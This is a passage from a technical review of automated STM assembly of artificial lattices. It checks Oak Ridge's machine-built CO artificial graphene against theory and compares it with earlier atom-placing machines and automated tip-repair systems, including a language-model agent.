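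The row of spectra supports the team's reading more strongly, because it is evidence against a dip caused only by reflections at the edge. In a plain circular enclosure with a radius of 4.5 nanometres, about the size of this lattice, the states that reach the exact centre lie about 0.3 electronvolts (eV) apart around this energy, so a spectrum taken there would have dips between them. Away from the centre, other states contribute and the dips fill in or shift. A minimum that stays at the same energy across the lattice is therefore hard to explain by edge reflections alone.

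### Comparing 80 millivolts with the theory

The preprint gives a spacing of 6*a* and a minimum near 80 millivolts, or +0.08 eV. The free-electron estimate for 6*a* is +0.31 eV, and counting electrons gives about +0.18 eV. The energy difference between the minimum and the shoulder is a separate check, because it equals the hopping strength *t* in the simplest model.

There are two ways to estimate *t*. One is to scale the 2012 value of 0.09 eV to the new spacing. The other is a formula from *Characterization of the Magnetism and Conformation of Single Porphyrin Molecules* (2022), which describes artificial graphene made with coronene, a flat hydrocarbon molecule, on the same copper surface:

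*t* = 4πħ²/(3√3 · *m*\* · *L*²)

With an effective mass of 0.38 electron masses, the formula gives 0.13 eV for the 2012 lattice, almost 50% above the published value, so it probably overestimates *t* here too.

| Quantity | Estimate for 6*a* | Estimate for 7*a* | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirac point, free electrons | +0.31 eV | +0.11 eV | +0.08 eV |
| Dirac point to M, scaled from 2012 | 0.14 eV | 0.10 eV | 0.17 eV |
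| Dirac point to M, coronene formula | 0.21 eV | 0.15 eV | 0.17 eV |

The position of the minimum fits 7*a* better, but its distance from the shoulder fits 6*a* better, since it lies between the two estimates for 6*a* and above both for 7*a*. This second check is imprecise because a shoulder has no sharp position, but it supports the team's assignment of the two features. It also suggests that the whole spectrum is about 0.2 eV lower than the free-electron estimate, with roughly the expected shape.

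The shift remains unexplained. One likely cause is that the estimate ignores how strongly CO scatters electrons and any charge that moves between the molecules and the copper. The mismatch is larger in another artificial graphene. In *Experimental observation of Dirac cones in artificial graphene lattices*, Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2020) covered copper with C₆₀, a ball-shaped carbon molecule, at a spacing of 4*a*. The free-electron estimate for that spacing is about +1.25 eV, but they found the Dirac point near +0.1 eV. A full layer of C₆₀ takes much more charge from copper than scattered CO does, so the comparison shows only that the estimate can be unreliable.

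Calculations that start from the atoms do not give a better rule. In *Density-functional investigation of molecular graphene*, the band crossing nearest the Fermi level lies at +0.13 eV for CO molecules 2*a* apart, −0.05 eV for 3*a* and +0.19 eV for 4*a*, whereas the free-electron estimate falls steadily over the same range. The calculated values are irregular partly because wider spacings produce several crossings, and the one nearest the Fermi level may not be the same crossing each time. The states at the crossing also extend well below the surface, while the free-electron picture confines them to two dimensions.

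A calibration error is another possible cause. With the uncorrected length scale, the targets would have been 6.74*a* apart, and the estimate for that spacing is +0.15 eV, much closer to the measurement. But the team restarted with corrected targets, and the distance to the shoulder also fits 6*a* better. Counting the copper sites between neighbouring molecules would show which spacing is correct.

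The small size of the lattice may also shift the minimum, since the estimate assumes an infinite one. Hammar and colleagues' method could test this, because it uses the same constants for copper but calculates the spectrum of a finite set of scatterers of realistic width. In their results, a spacing of 1.92 nanometres puts the minimum close to the Fermi level, and smaller spacings move the spectrum up, so the Oak Ridge value at least has the expected positive sign. Running the same calculation for 37 scatterers 1.52 nanometres apart would give a fairer comparison than the free-electron estimate.

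### How much 37 molecules can show

A finite piece of graphene has separate energy levels rather than continuous bands, as *Electronic structure of triangular, hexagonal and round graphene flakes* (2008) explains. If the Oak Ridge lattice is a hexagon with four molecules on each side, its 54 electron sites are connected in the same way as the carbon atoms in circumcoronene, a flat molecule of 19 fused rings.

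The tight-binding model for those 54 sites has no energy level within 0.34*t* of the Dirac energy. With *t* at 0.14 eV, this leaves a gap about 0.10 eV wide. A perfect lattice of this size would therefore produce a dip, even though it has too few levels to form the V of an infinite honeycomb.

The levels in the real lattice are less distinct because its edges are open. An electron near the Dirac energy, moving at about 280 kilometres per second, covers the 4.5 nanometres from the centre to a corner in about 16 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). This short stay blurs each level by about 0.04 eV. The builders of the coronene lattices packed extra molecules around them as walls, and *Topological property of graphene with triangular array of nanoholes* also reserves some of the CO molecules in its design to shape the edge. The 37 molecules at Oak Ridge were used only for the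 lattice.

Hammar and colleagues calculated the spectrum at the centre of lattices of 30, 90, 182 and 306 scatterers and found that it approached a V at around 100 to 200 scatterers. The Oak Ridge lattice is close in size to the smallest of these, so its spectra can show that states are scarce near one energy, but they are a poor test of whether the number of states rises in a straight line on either side.

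The spectra are also a weak check on the placement of the molecules. A large area with the wrong spacing should shift the minimum, and the row of spectra showed no such variation. A single misplaced molecule is harder to detect. Hammar and colleagues suggest that a defect made from the same kind of molecule as the lattice scatters electrons too weakly to leave a sharp peak in the spectrum.

*Matter Waves in Atomic Artificial Graphene* (2014) similarly found that the Dirac features survive when 2 percent of the sites are empty, in a model of cold atoms with about 2,000 scatterers. That result does not apply directly to a lattice of 37 molecules, where a single missing molecule leaves 2.7 percent of the sites empty. But it suggests that a larger automated lattice could tolerate a few mistakes, and that a spectrum with clear Dirac features would not prove the lattice was free of them.

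A lattice built by hand would have helped answer several of these questions. If an expert's lattice of the same size and spacing also had its minimum at 80 millivolts, the automated construction would not be the cause of the shift from the estimate. Baddorf and colleagues had already assembled islands of CO and measured their spectra by early 2024, but the later paper includes none of those spectra. Scattering 37 molecules irregularly over the same area would be another useful control, since a dip that depends on the honeycomb should disappear in that arrangement.

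The team could also repeat the measurement at other spacings. The minimum should move down by about 0.20 eV from 6*a* to 7*a* and by another 0.13 eV at 8*a*, according to the free-electron estimate. These differences should be more reliable than the absolute values, because a constant error would cancel. Yang and colleagues reported in their March 2026 talk that they could control both the lattice spacing and the Fermi level, but their abstract gives no figures.

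### Measuring energy against momentum

A dI/dV spectrum adds up states of every momentum, so it tests graphene's linear relation between energy and momentum only indirectly. A honeycomb may also have more than one Dirac point. *p Orbital Flat Band and Dirac Cone in the Electronic Honeycomb Lattice* (Gardenier, van den Broeke and colleagues, 2020) describes another set of bands that forms when electrons occupy more complicated states on each site.

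Yue and colleagues measured the relation between energy and momentum directly with angle-resolved photoemission. Light knocks electrons out of a surface, and a detector records their energies and their angles, which give their momentum. In the C₆₀ layer on copper, they saw straight bands that converge at K, with a slope corresponding to an electron speed of about 400 kilometres per second. The method detects only occupied states, so they could not see the part of the bands above the Fermi level. On gold, where the Dirac point lay about 0.2 eV below the Fermi level, they saw both halves of the crossing.

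Photoemission would not work on the Oak Ridge lattice. Yue and colleagues note that structures built with an STM tip are too small for the technique, so they used molecules that arrange themselves over a whole crystal.

An STM can recover some information about electrons' momentum from the ripples they make around a defect. The wavelength of the ripples depends on the momentum, so a series of maps at different voltages traces out the bands. *Tailoring Dirac Fermions in Molecular Graphene* (Gomes, Mar and colleagues) describes adding defects to the team's CO lattices for this purpose, and *Momentum-Space Imaging of the Dirac Band Structure in Molecular Graphene* (Stephenson, Gomes and colleagues, 2014) presents further work with the method.

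Thirty-seven molecules are probably also too few to tell a straight band from a curved one, and the team would need a much larger lattice to do so. A patch 9 nanometres across can separate momenta only if they differ by at least about 2π/9, or 0.7 per nanometre, which is a quarter of the distance from zero momentum to K. Near the Dirac point, this corresponds to an energy difference of about 0.15 eV, almost the entire distance between the measured dip and the shoulder.

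### "Exactly like real graphene"

The measurements imply large differences from graphene. If the distance from the dip to the shoulder is the hopping strength *t*, then *t* is about a sixteenth of its value in graphene, and the electrons travel at about 340 kilometres per second, a third of their speed in graphene. The Dirac point is not unique to graphene, since the kagome and Lieb lattices have it too, but the laboratory's announcement, as AZoNano published it, calls it "a unique electronic signature" and says that finding it proved the material "behaved exactly like real graphene".

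The team measured only the density of states. Real graphene also has an unusual quantum Hall effect, in which its conductance changes in distinctive steps in a strong magnetic field, and its electrons can pass through barriers that would reflect ordinary electrons. A dip in the spectrum is not enough to show that the artificial graphene has either property.

Hari Manoharan, who led the 2012 experiment, told Physics World in *designer graphene makes its debut* that his team had confirmed massless Dirac electrons by measuring the conductance spectrum and matching it to the two-dimensional Dirac equation. But his team had much larger lattices and had also tested the theory in several other ways. Narasimha and colleagues more modestly describe the dip and shoulders in their spectra as consistent with the trends in earlier reports. That description is fair, and the spectra are enough to show that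 the automated system built a lattice regular enough to alter the copper's electrons in roughly the intended way.

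## Other machines that build with single atoms and molecules

Narasimha and colleagues write that "fully automated fabrication of artificial lattices" with an STM had not been demonstrated before. Machines had been placing atoms for more than a decade by then. Some placed far more units than the Oak Ridge system or had higher reported success rates, and the largest build used no machine learning. Whether the statement is true depends on what counts as fully automated.

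### Building by fixed rules

The idea dates back to at least November 2003, when Celotta, Stroscio and colleagues (2003) of NIST gave a conference talk titled *Autonomous Atom Assembly*. They noted that people had until then moved atoms by hand or with rudimentary computer help. Stroscio, Celotta and colleagues (2014) published the full account in *Autonomous Assembly of Atomically Perfect Nanostructures Using a Scanning Tunneling Microscope*.

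The NIST machine followed much the same cycle as Oak Ridge's. The microscope scanned the surface for available atoms, and the software took a list of target coordinates, calculated a path for each atom and sent the tip along it. The tip moved each cobalt atom by bonding with it temporarily and taking it along. The machine made a square, a triangle, a circle and the NIST logo on copper this way. The logo fits within 40 by 17 nanometres.

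It also worked with molecules. According to NIST's *Autonomous Atom Assembly of Nanostructures using a Scanning Tunneling Microscope*, a public summary of the work, the team built lattices of carbon monoxide (CO) and left vacancies in them to act as quantum dots, small regions that confine electrons. The team also used the STM to measure how the machine's cobalt structures confined the copper's surface electrons. The machine had assembled the CO lattices more than ten years before the Oak Ridge preprint.

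The human role at NIST is a little less clear. According to the summary, construction took place "without human intervention", but the paper's abstract rules out only intervention "to place each atom". An operator could still have repaired the tip between moves or between builds.

Two years later, a group at Delft University of Technology used NIST's method to build a much larger structure, described in *A kilobyte rewritable atomic memory* (Kalff, Rebergen and colleagues, 2016). They covered a copper crystal with a single layer of chlorine atoms in a square grid, with about one site in nine left empty. They then moved these vacancies instead of moving atoms added to the surface. When the tip injects a current of about one microampere next to a vacancy, the neighbouring chlorine atom can hop into the gap, so the vacancy moves one step the other way.

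Each bit of the memory is a chlorine atom and a vacancy, one above the other, and their order determines whether the bit is 0 or 1. The finished memory held 1,016 bytes, which required 8,128 vacancies in chosen places, about 220 times the number of molecules in the Oak Ridge lattice.

The Delft machine built the memory in blocks of 64 bits, and each block took about ten minutes. At that rate, the 127 working blocks would have taken about 21 hours, somewhat less than the Oak Ridge run. The Delft machine placed a vacancy about every nine seconds on average, while the Oak Ridge machine took about 40 minutes per molecule.

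Most of this difference comes from the surface. The chlorine layer already contained nearly the right number of vacancies, spread evenly enough that few had to be moved far. A vacancy also cannot come to rest between grid sites or stick to the wrong part of the copper, as a CO molecule can. With a good tip, more than 99 percent of the vacancies that moved went in the intended direction, although getting one to move could take several attempts.

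The rest of the difference comes from how each move is checked. The Oak Ridge system scans the whole area again after every move. At Delft, the tip compared the heights at just two points, the chlorine atom's old position and its new one, which was enough to show whether the atom had hopped. A similar check might save Oak Ridge a good deal of time, since a CO molecule that has arrived should be directly under the tip, but finding one that went astray would still take a scan.

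Kalff and colleagues solved several of the planning problems that Oak Ridge later faced. Their software also matched each vacancy to a target by minimising the total distance, and it used A\*, a standard search method, to find routes that kept vacancies apart. If a vacancy moved the wrong way, the software recalculated the matching, whereas Oak Ridge keeps its matching fixed.

They also had a solution for blocked targets. Suppose three vacancies stand between a fourth and its target. The machine moves the one nearest the target into it, the next into the place the first has left, and so on until the fourth has moved up. This works because all vacancies are identical. CO molecules are identical too, so the same method could help at Oak Ridge as its lattices become more crowded.

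The Delft system used a tip voltage and position that people had found, and no part of it learned. The current had to be between 0.5 and 1.5 microamperes, depending on the shape of the tip's apex. The machine could skip damaged areas of the surface, and it marked 17 blocks as broken and built around them.

The memory is a regular array, but it was built to store text, and the team did not test it as an artificial lattice. Physicists did build artificial lattices on the same kind of surface in 2017. They arranged vacancies into a small Lieb lattice and into chains with alternating strong and weak links, and measured the electron states of both. They said automated building could be combined with their approach, which suggests that they had moved the vacancies under manual control. Those lattices are therefore not evidence against Oak Ridge's statement.

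### Peeling a molecule out of a layer

Leinen, Esders and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous robotic nanofabrication with reinforcement learning*, gave a learning program a harder mechanical task. They worked at the Jülich research centre and the Technical University of Berlin with PTCDA, a flat molecule that forms a tight layer on silver. The tip bonds to an oxygen atom at one end of the molecule and must lift it out of the layer. This is difficult because hydrogen bonds tie the molecule to its neighbours, and on most paths they hold it more strongly than the tip does.

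At each step the agent raised the tip by 0.01 nanometres and could also shift it sideways in one of four directions. A lift succeeded when the tip was more than 1.4 nanometres up and still held the molecule, so a full lift took about 140 decisions. At Oak Ridge, an episode has at most ten decisions. The agent received +1 for success, −1 if the bond to the tip broke, and 0.01 for each step in between.

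In simulation, a standard learning method usually needed more than 150 episodes to find a working path. This was too slow for a real microscope, because the tip was likely to change before then. The team therefore had the agent take 90 percent of its training examples from a simple model of the task, which it built from its own experience, and give extra weight to the places where the bond had broken. With these changes, the agent learned quickly enough to work on the microscope, where it removed 16 molecules and left a pattern of holes.

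The team also tested whether it needed reinforcement learning by trying a simpler program that stayed as far as possible from every place where the bond had already broken. That program never succeeded because it kept getting stuck in dead ends. Oak Ridge did not run a comparable test.

Another result is relevant to Oak Ridge's decision to retrain for a new tip. Agents that had solved the task once with one tip did better with other tips than agents that started from scratch. They had learned to begin by pulling in the direction that peels the molecule out along its long axis, which works for almost any tip. Some of what a policy learns is therefore about the molecule and the surface, and remains useful when the tip changes.

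People still did part of the work. After each lift, an experimenter put the molecule down elsewhere on the silver and took an image to check that it had left a hole. Removing a molecule took five to ten minutes, but the team had slowed the process so that they could watch it.

The figures for tip damage are useful because few groups publish them. The apex changed in 20 percent of the removals, which Leinen and colleagues left out of their statistics, and in 15 percent of the attempts to put a molecule down. If the two risks are independent, the tip changed shape for about one molecule in three. At these rates, a machine would have almost no chance of removing 16 molecules in a row with the same apex.

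### A kagome lattice of silver atoms

Chen and colleagues at Aalto University in Finland built the closest precedent for Oak Ridge's agent. Their agent moved silver atoms across a silver surface and learned entirely on the microscope. In each episode, it had up to five moves to bring an atom to a target no more than 2 nanometres away.

After about 2,000 episodes, or 6,000 moves, the Aalto agent succeeded in 100 out of 100 episodes. An episode counted as a success if it ended within 0.166 nanometres of the target, which is 58 percent of the spacing between silver atoms. The average error in the agent's best series was 0.089 nanometres. Oak Ridge's tolerance for its first unit cell was looser, at 118 percent of the spacing between copper atoms.

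Even an atom placed within this tolerance may not be in the right site. A silver atom can rest in two kinds of hollow on the surface, and the team set the targets without knowing where the hollows were. They estimated that the agent put the atom in the nearest available site 93 percent of the time if the atom could reach only one kind of hollow, and 61 percent of the time if it could reach both.

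Chen and colleagues also compared their agent with a simple program that always used 10 millivolts and a conductance equivalent to 60 nanoamperes at that voltage. With the tip in three different conditions, the fixed settings succeeded 100, 92 and 68 percent of the time. After further training, the agent succeeded more than 95 percent of the time in the two conditions where the fixed settings had done worse. A comparison like this would be the most informative test of how much learning helps at Oak Ridge.

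With a good tip, three or four well-chosen numbers worked as well as a neural network, but learning helped when the tip changed. The experiment used silver atoms rather than CO molecules, but it suggests that an agent at Oak Ridge would be useful mainly after a change in the apex. When that happened, the Oak Ridge team stopped the program and called an operator.

The successful settings were also public. The Aalto agent chose from conductances between 3 and 6 microamperes per volt. The narrower ranges that the Oak Ridge researchers used for their second batch of training data correspond to about 2.3 to 9, so the two laboratories had settled on similar tip-to-surface distances for different particles.

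The Aalto team then used the agent with its matching and path-planning software to build a kagome lattice of 42 silver atoms. The agent had learned to move atoms up to 2 nanometres at a time, so the planner split longer moves into short stages. One or two sites in the finished lattice may hold a pair of atoms instead of a single one, but the team thinks these pairs formed before construction began.

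Chen and colleagues describe the assembly system as fully autonomous, but, as at Oak Ridge, its autonomy does not cover serious tip damage. The tip crashed deeply into the surface several times during training, and the researchers had to reshape it before continuing. The agent's performance then recovered within a few hundred episodes.

The paper includes an image of the kagome lattice but no measurement of its electrons, so it shows that the machine could build the pattern but not whether the pattern worked as an electronic lattice.

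### Steering without touching

Ramsauer, Oliver Hofmann and their colleagues in Graz avoided most of the tip problem by keeping the tip further away. Their molecule has a positive and a negative end, so the electric field of a voltage pulse can push it across a silver surface. The team fixed the voltage and the tip's height in advance, so the agent chose only where to put the tip, from a grid of 225 positions around the molecule.

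The team described the molecule's situation by its distance and angle from the goal, which gave 5,400 combinations. Trying every tip position in every situation would have taken more than 1.2 million pulses. Instead, the program scored each pulse against every possible goal, so a single pulse updated all 5,400 situations at once. For example, a pulse that moves the molecule half a nanometre to the left is a good result for a goal on the left and a bad one for a goal on the right.

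Training took 2,256 pulses and about half a day, or roughly 19 seconds per pulse. In the final test, 82 percent of the pulses moved the molecule towards its goal, by 0.77 nanometres on average. The agent needed about 63 pulses to move the molecule around a square with 10-nanometre sides. The team estimated that about 36 would be enough under ideal conditions.

The study used 12,379 pulses, all with the same tip. This is more than ten times the number of moves in the Oak Ridge run, which had to stop for tip conditioning. But the positioning was less precise, because each goal was a circle with a radius of 1.5 nanometres, about the distance between neighbouring molecules in the Oak Ridge lattice. Ramsauer and colleagues say they could have used a smaller circle, but they did not test one. They also moved only a single molecule and built nothing with it.

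The Aalto team used a similar method to learn from failed moves. If an atom missed its target, the program also stored the move as though the atom's landing spot had been the target. Oak Ridge added noise to its recorded moves, which is simpler but does not turn failed moves into successful examples.

### Breaking bonds in a chosen order

More recent work has moved from arranging molecules to changing them. Wu, Aapro and colleagues (2024), in *Precise large-scale chemical transformations on surfaces*, used deep learning to automate bond breaking with an STM, as the first step of a reaction that joins molecules together. In the same year, Su and colleagues in Singapore reported an "atomic robotic probe". The review *When Organic Chemistry Meets Surface Science* describes an automated synthesis of larger triangulenes, triangular fragments of graphene, in which AI both guided and carried out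 the reactions.

*Deep learning driving autonomous molecular reactions with single-bond selectivity* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, Shanghai University, *Nature Communications*, 2026) reports the most detailed success rates. The team used a porphyrin, a ring-shaped molecule, with a bromine atom at each of its four corners, and placed it on gold. The agent had to remove the bromine atoms one at a time in a set order, choosing the tip's position, the voltage and the current for each attempt.

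An attempt could break the right bond, do nothing, or go wrong by breaking the wrong bond, breaking several at once or destroying the molecule. The figures below compare the first and last 30 percent of the agent's training for removing the atoms in order around the ring.

| Bromine atom | Success, early | Failure, early | Success, late | Failure, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24% | 49% | 52% | 19% |
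| Second | 15% | 41% | 56% | 23% |
| Third | 31% | 24% | 70% | 22% |
| Fourth | 15% | 15% | 78% | 11% |

In the remaining attempts nothing happened, and the agent could try again. The chance of eventually removing the right atom is therefore the success rate divided by the sum of the success and failure rates. For the first atom, this gives 52/(52 + 19), or 73 percent, late in training. Multiplying the chances for all four steps gives about 35 percent for the complete sequence, compared with 2 or 3 percent early in training.

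This calculation is rough because it assumes that the steps are independent and that a failed attempt leaves the molecule unchanged. The agent was still trying new settings late in its training, so it might do better if it always used its best ones. By this estimate, it would spoil about two molecules for each one it finished. That may be acceptable when the surface has plenty of spare molecules, but it would be a serious problem in a lattice where each molecule has to react in its place.

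The figures do show clearly that the agent improved at every step.

Zhu and colleagues used the molecule's symmetry to get eight training examples from each attempt. The porphyrin looks the same after a quarter turn, so an attempt that broke the wrong bond is equivalent to one that broke the right bond with the tip in a different place. The copper surface at Oak Ridge looks nearly the same after a 60-degree turn, so a similar method could have produced more training examples from the recorded moves there, to the extent that the tip is also symmetrical.

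These systems usually need new labelled images for each new molecule, which would slow their wider use. *Physics-Grounded Simulation Enables Zero-Shot Molecular and Reaction Analysis in Scanning Tunneling Microscopy* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an image model trained without any real images of the molecule it had to find. On real images of that molecule on Cu(111), the model scored up to 0.92 on a scale where 1 means no missed and no false detections. The system analyses images and doesn't control a microscope, but a machine that builds with molecules could use the same kind of model as its first step.

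### Comparing the records

| Laboratory | What the machine did | Reported success | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2014 | Built shapes from cobalt atoms and lattices from CO | No rate in its public summary | Chose the target positions |
| Delft, 2016 | Placed 8,128 vacancies | Over 99% of hops in the right direction with a good tip | Prepared the surface, found the settings |
| Jülich and Berlin, 2020 | Removed 16 molecules from a layer | Varied with the tip | Put the molecules down, checked the holes |
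| Aalto, 2022 | Built a lattice of 42 silver atoms | 100 of 100 episodes, within 0.166 nanometres | Reshaped the tip after crashes in training |
| Graz, 2023 | Steered one molecule | 82% of pulses towards the goal | Isolated the molecule, fixed the voltage and height |
| Shanghai, 2026 | Broke four bonds in a set order | 50 to 78% of attempts, late in training | Set the order of the bonds |
| Oak Ridge, 2025 | Built a lattice of 37 CO molecules | No rate; about 24 iterations per molecule | Calibrated lengths, adjusted path rules, repaired the tip |

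The success rates measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the machines. Delft's 99 percent is for a single hop of about a third of a nanometre and counts only vacancies that moved. Aalto's 100 percent allows up to five moves. In Graz, a pulse counted as a success if it moved the molecule any closer to its goal.

Oak Ridge's average of 24 iterations per molecule is not directly comparable with Aalto's limit of five, because Aalto counted each short stage as a separate episode. An atom that had to travel 6 nanometres would go through at least three stages and could use up to 15 moves. Aalto's best series also comes from a period when the tip was working well, whereas the Oak Ridge average covers the whole run.

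The two largest structures, at Delft and Aalto, suggest that fixed rules are enough to place thousands of units if the surface is regular and a person can find settings that work. A learning agent is more useful when the tip keeps changing, or when nobody knows the right motion beforehand, as with the molecules in the Jülich layer. The Oak Ridge task lies somewhere between these cases, because its researchers knew roughly which settings to use but their tip changed often.

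### How much of the Oak Ridge system was new

If "fully automated" means that software chooses and carries out every move, NIST had built CO lattices automatically by 2014, and Aalto had built a kagome lattice that way by 2022. Narasimha and colleagues cite both groups, crediting NIST with combining image processing, path planning and instrument control, and Aalto with using reinforcement learning to create artificial structures. They also cite a 2023 patent titled *Artificial Intelligence Driven Automated Atomic Manipulation*.

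The phrase could also mean that the machine repairs its own tip. The Oak Ridge team's remarks on tip conditioning suggest that it has this stricter meaning in mind. None of the machines in the table did that, so the statement may then be correct, but Oak Ridge's machine did not meet the standard either. (In October 2026, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, reported that language-model agents had conditioned STM tips unaided, though not while building anything.)

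The Oak Ridge lattice was not the first fully automated one on either reading, and the paper doesn't claim that it was. In a later review, Narasimha, Bulanadi and colleagues drop the word "semi-automated" and describe "the autonomous construction of an artificial graphene lattice".

These machines also had precedents for most of the system's parts, including image recognition, path planning, and learning which voltage and conductance to use.

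Narasimha and colleagues contrast offline training with earlier work, in which agents learned by trial and error on the instrument. This is fair for the STM builders they cite, although the Jülich team had also started some of its agents with experience from another tip. By 2024, Oak Ridge researchers had used similar offline training on a different microscope. They recorded how voltage pulses moved the boundaries between regions of opposite electric polarisation in a thin film, built a model from these records, and trained an agent on the model. The 2025 work applied learning from records to placing molecules.

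The paths along the crystal axes have a partial precedent at Delft, where the team moved every vacancy along the rows of the chlorine grid because it could not reliably move one diagonally. Oak Ridge appears to be the first to use the axes as a remedy for stuck molecules, but its team has not measured how much this helps.

Oak Ridge's strongest claim to novelty is that it combined a learning builder with an electronic test of what it built in one experiment. Gomes and colleagues had the spectra in 2012 but no learning agent, and Aalto had an agent and a lattice but published no spectrum. NIST had measured the electrons in its machine-built structures, but its settings did not come from learning, and its summary mentions no honeycomb or Dirac point.

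This is a modest but useful advance on the earlier machines, because a picture of correctly placed molecules does not prove that the electrons behave as intended. The result would be more convincing if another laboratory repeated it. Yang and colleagues' March 2026 talk on graphitic and kagome lattices is not an independent repetition, because six of the seven people who wrote its abstract also wrote the Oak Ridge paper. The seventh, Wonhee Ko, is at the University of Tennessee, where Yang now also works. In the abstract, Yang and colleagues report "substantial improvements in speed and accuracy" from reinforcement learning but give no numbers, and they do not say whether the agent or a person built the kagome lattice.

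## Experiments on replacing the operator

Repairing the tip was the Oak Ridge operator's most disruptive task. To take over this job, a program would have to recognise a bad tip, restore it and check the result. No sensor in an STM shows the tip's apex, so the program must judge it from the images or spectra it produces. Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues (2026) recall in *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* that their group at the University of Nottingham tried to automate tip repair in 2011, using a genetic algorithm to improve a tip's images without human help. Several laboratories have since built complete repair routines.

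### Judging a tip by its images

In *Autonomous Scanning Probe Microscopy in-situ Tip Conditioning through Machine Learning*, Rashidi and Wolkow (2018) trained a neural network on STM images of silicon. The network recognised degraded tips in 97 percent of test cases. When it found one, their program pressed the tip into a spot set aside for repairs.

Krull and colleagues went further in 2020 with DeepSPM, a system that chose where to scan, assessed its data with neural networks and used an RL agent to repair the tip. It could run for several days without supervision, according to *Putting artificial intelligence to work in the lab*, an announcement by the Australian research centre FLEET. DeepSPM only collected images, which made repairs easier to fit in because it could continue on a fresh patch of surface afterwards. A machine halfway through building a lattice has to return to that lattice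 after a repair.

The usual repairs to the tip, such as pressing it into metal or pulsing the voltage, have unpredictable effects, so the operator checks the result and tries again. *Generative Image Restoration and Super-Resolution using Physics-Informed Synthetic Data* (Kolev, Rodani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier reinforcement learning agent that chose among six repairs. It worked four to five times faster than random choice, which is an easy baseline to beat.

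Image classifiers can need a lot of labelled data; one that judges the tip partway through a scan took 6,167 images to train. *Automated Scanning Probe Tip State Classification without Machine Learning* (Barker, Blowey and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that needs only one reference image of a known surface feature, which it compares with each new image. CO molecules on copper should all look alike, so they could serve as that feature at Oak Ridge.

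Kolev and colleagues repair the image instead of the tip. They took 36 clean images of hydrogen-covered silicon, added artificial faults such as double tips, blurring and noisy lines, and trained generative models to recover the originals. The models can also fill in an image from a half or a quarter of its scan lines, which cuts scanning time two- to fourfold. They warn that such models can add features that aren't there, and recommend the method for well-understood surfaces. CO on copper is well understood, but a bad tip would still pull badly on the molecules even if processing cleaned up its images.

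### Why a sharp image is not enough

A tip can give sharp images and still be poor for spectroscopy. If the cluster of atoms at its end is contaminated or awkwardly shaped, its own electron states add false features to every spectrum.

In *Automated collection and categorisation of STM images and STS spectra*, Barker and Sweetman (2025) measured how often this happens on gold with a scattering of tin phthalocyanine, a ring-shaped molecule with a tin atom at its centre. Their program first checked that the current fell exponentially with distance, then compared an image of a molecule with a reference. Eighty-six tips passed both checks. The program also took spectra of bare gold, whose surface state should appear as a step at −0.48 volts. Only 30 of the 86 tips (35 percent) passed this test.

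The average of 49 molecular spectra taken with good tips had a clear peak near 0.8 volts. The peak was much less prominent in the average of 71 spectra taken with bad tips, so anyone who had checked only the images could have missed a real property of the molecule.

Barker and Sweetman judged the gold spectra with a neural network and with a simple rule that measures how far a spectrum departs from an ideal step. When either method approved a spectrum, it was right about 85 percent of the time. The rule approved only 53 percent of the usable spectra, compared with 70 percent for the network, but it needs much less labelled data.

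The same test should work on copper, which has a similar surface state. A program could have used the Oak Ridge team's bare-copper spectrum to accept or reject the tip before measuring the lattice.

*Automated Tip Conditioning for Scanning Tunneling Spectroscopy*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, had already described a tip-repair routine based on gold's surface state in 2021. The program finds a flat square of gold 5 nanometres wide and takes two spectra there. It evaluates the second because the tip often changes during the first measurement after a repair. If the spectrum is poor, the program pushes the tip 2 nanometres into the gold, then moves at least 15 nanometres away to avoid any debris before trying again. It stops after two good results in a row.

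The program took 2 to 5 hours on average to repair a tip, so a single repair at that pace would take 8 to 20 percent as long as the Oak Ridge run. Some of the delay may be unnecessary. The program's default model recognised only 67 percent of the usable spectra in its test set. If its classifications are independent, a good tip has a 45 percent chance of passing twice in a row, so the program will often push a good tip into the gold again. Wang and colleagues suggest running the program overnight or between shifts, when the lost time matters less.

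Moving molecules tests a tip in another way, because it depends on the force between the tip's apex and the molecule. Alonso Perez and colleagues show an electron-microscope picture of a tip that looks mangled but gave sharp atomic images and moved caesium atoms precisely. They do not report how it performed in spectroscopy. In other work, the group used copper-loaded tips both to place copper atoms and to take their spectra, so one tip can do both jobs. But if a program accepts a tip because it moves molecules well, the tip's spectra may still not be clean.

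Scanbot, a tip-shaping program described by New Horizons SPM, has a similar weakness. It rates a tip by the size and roundness of the dent it leaves in clean metal, and its developers acknowledge that this does not test how well the tip performs in spectroscopy. They propose adding a surface-state test based on Wang and colleagues' work.

### Choosing the imaging settings

Before it built the lattice, the Oak Ridge group had automated another of the operator's jobs, which was finding good control settings for STM imaging. Narasimha and four colleagues did this in 2024 using Bayesian optimisation. After each trial, this method updates an estimate of how image quality depends on the settings and of how uncertain that estimate is. It then tries a combination that is likely to work well or whose result is uncertain. This takes far fewer trials than testing every combination, since three settings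 with ten values each would require 1,000 trials.

Cheng and colleagues note that many frameworks of this kind treat tip conditioning as a separate procedure. A search that starts with a bad tip can only find the settings that suit that tip.

### A language model repairs the tip

All these programs check for problems their designers anticipated. Cheng and colleagues at Boston College tested whether a large language model could condition tips more flexibly by diagnosing problems and choosing the next step. They used tungsten tips on a crystal of iron telluride at 4.5 kelvin.

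Their software, Quailbot, gives the model commands to read a setting, change it, sweep it between two values, or carry out a named action. After every change, the software returns linked measurements, such as a live scan, before the model chooses its next step. The operator decides which commands are available.

A person first trained the agent to use the instrument. The lessons covered voltage pulses, a treatment called shaking, which repeatedly punches the tip into the surface, and how to tell a dirty surface from a bad tip. The agent wrote what it learned into a memory that eventually held 40 entries. In its final training run, it still needed two corrections.

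Cheng and colleagues then tried the agent in several situations:

| Situation | Human help during the run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately damaged tip | None | Good tip after 71 minutes |
| Jammed positioning motor, mentioned in the instructions | None | Good tip after 116 minutes |
| Same jam and instructions, smaller model | One message to resume | No good tip |
| Jammed motor, not mentioned at first | Operator disclosed the jam and raised the motor's voltage | Good tip |
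| Bent tip, not mentioned | Operator rejected a false success and later took over | No good tip |
| No clean surface within reach | Operator rotated the sample | Good tip 29 minutes after restarting |

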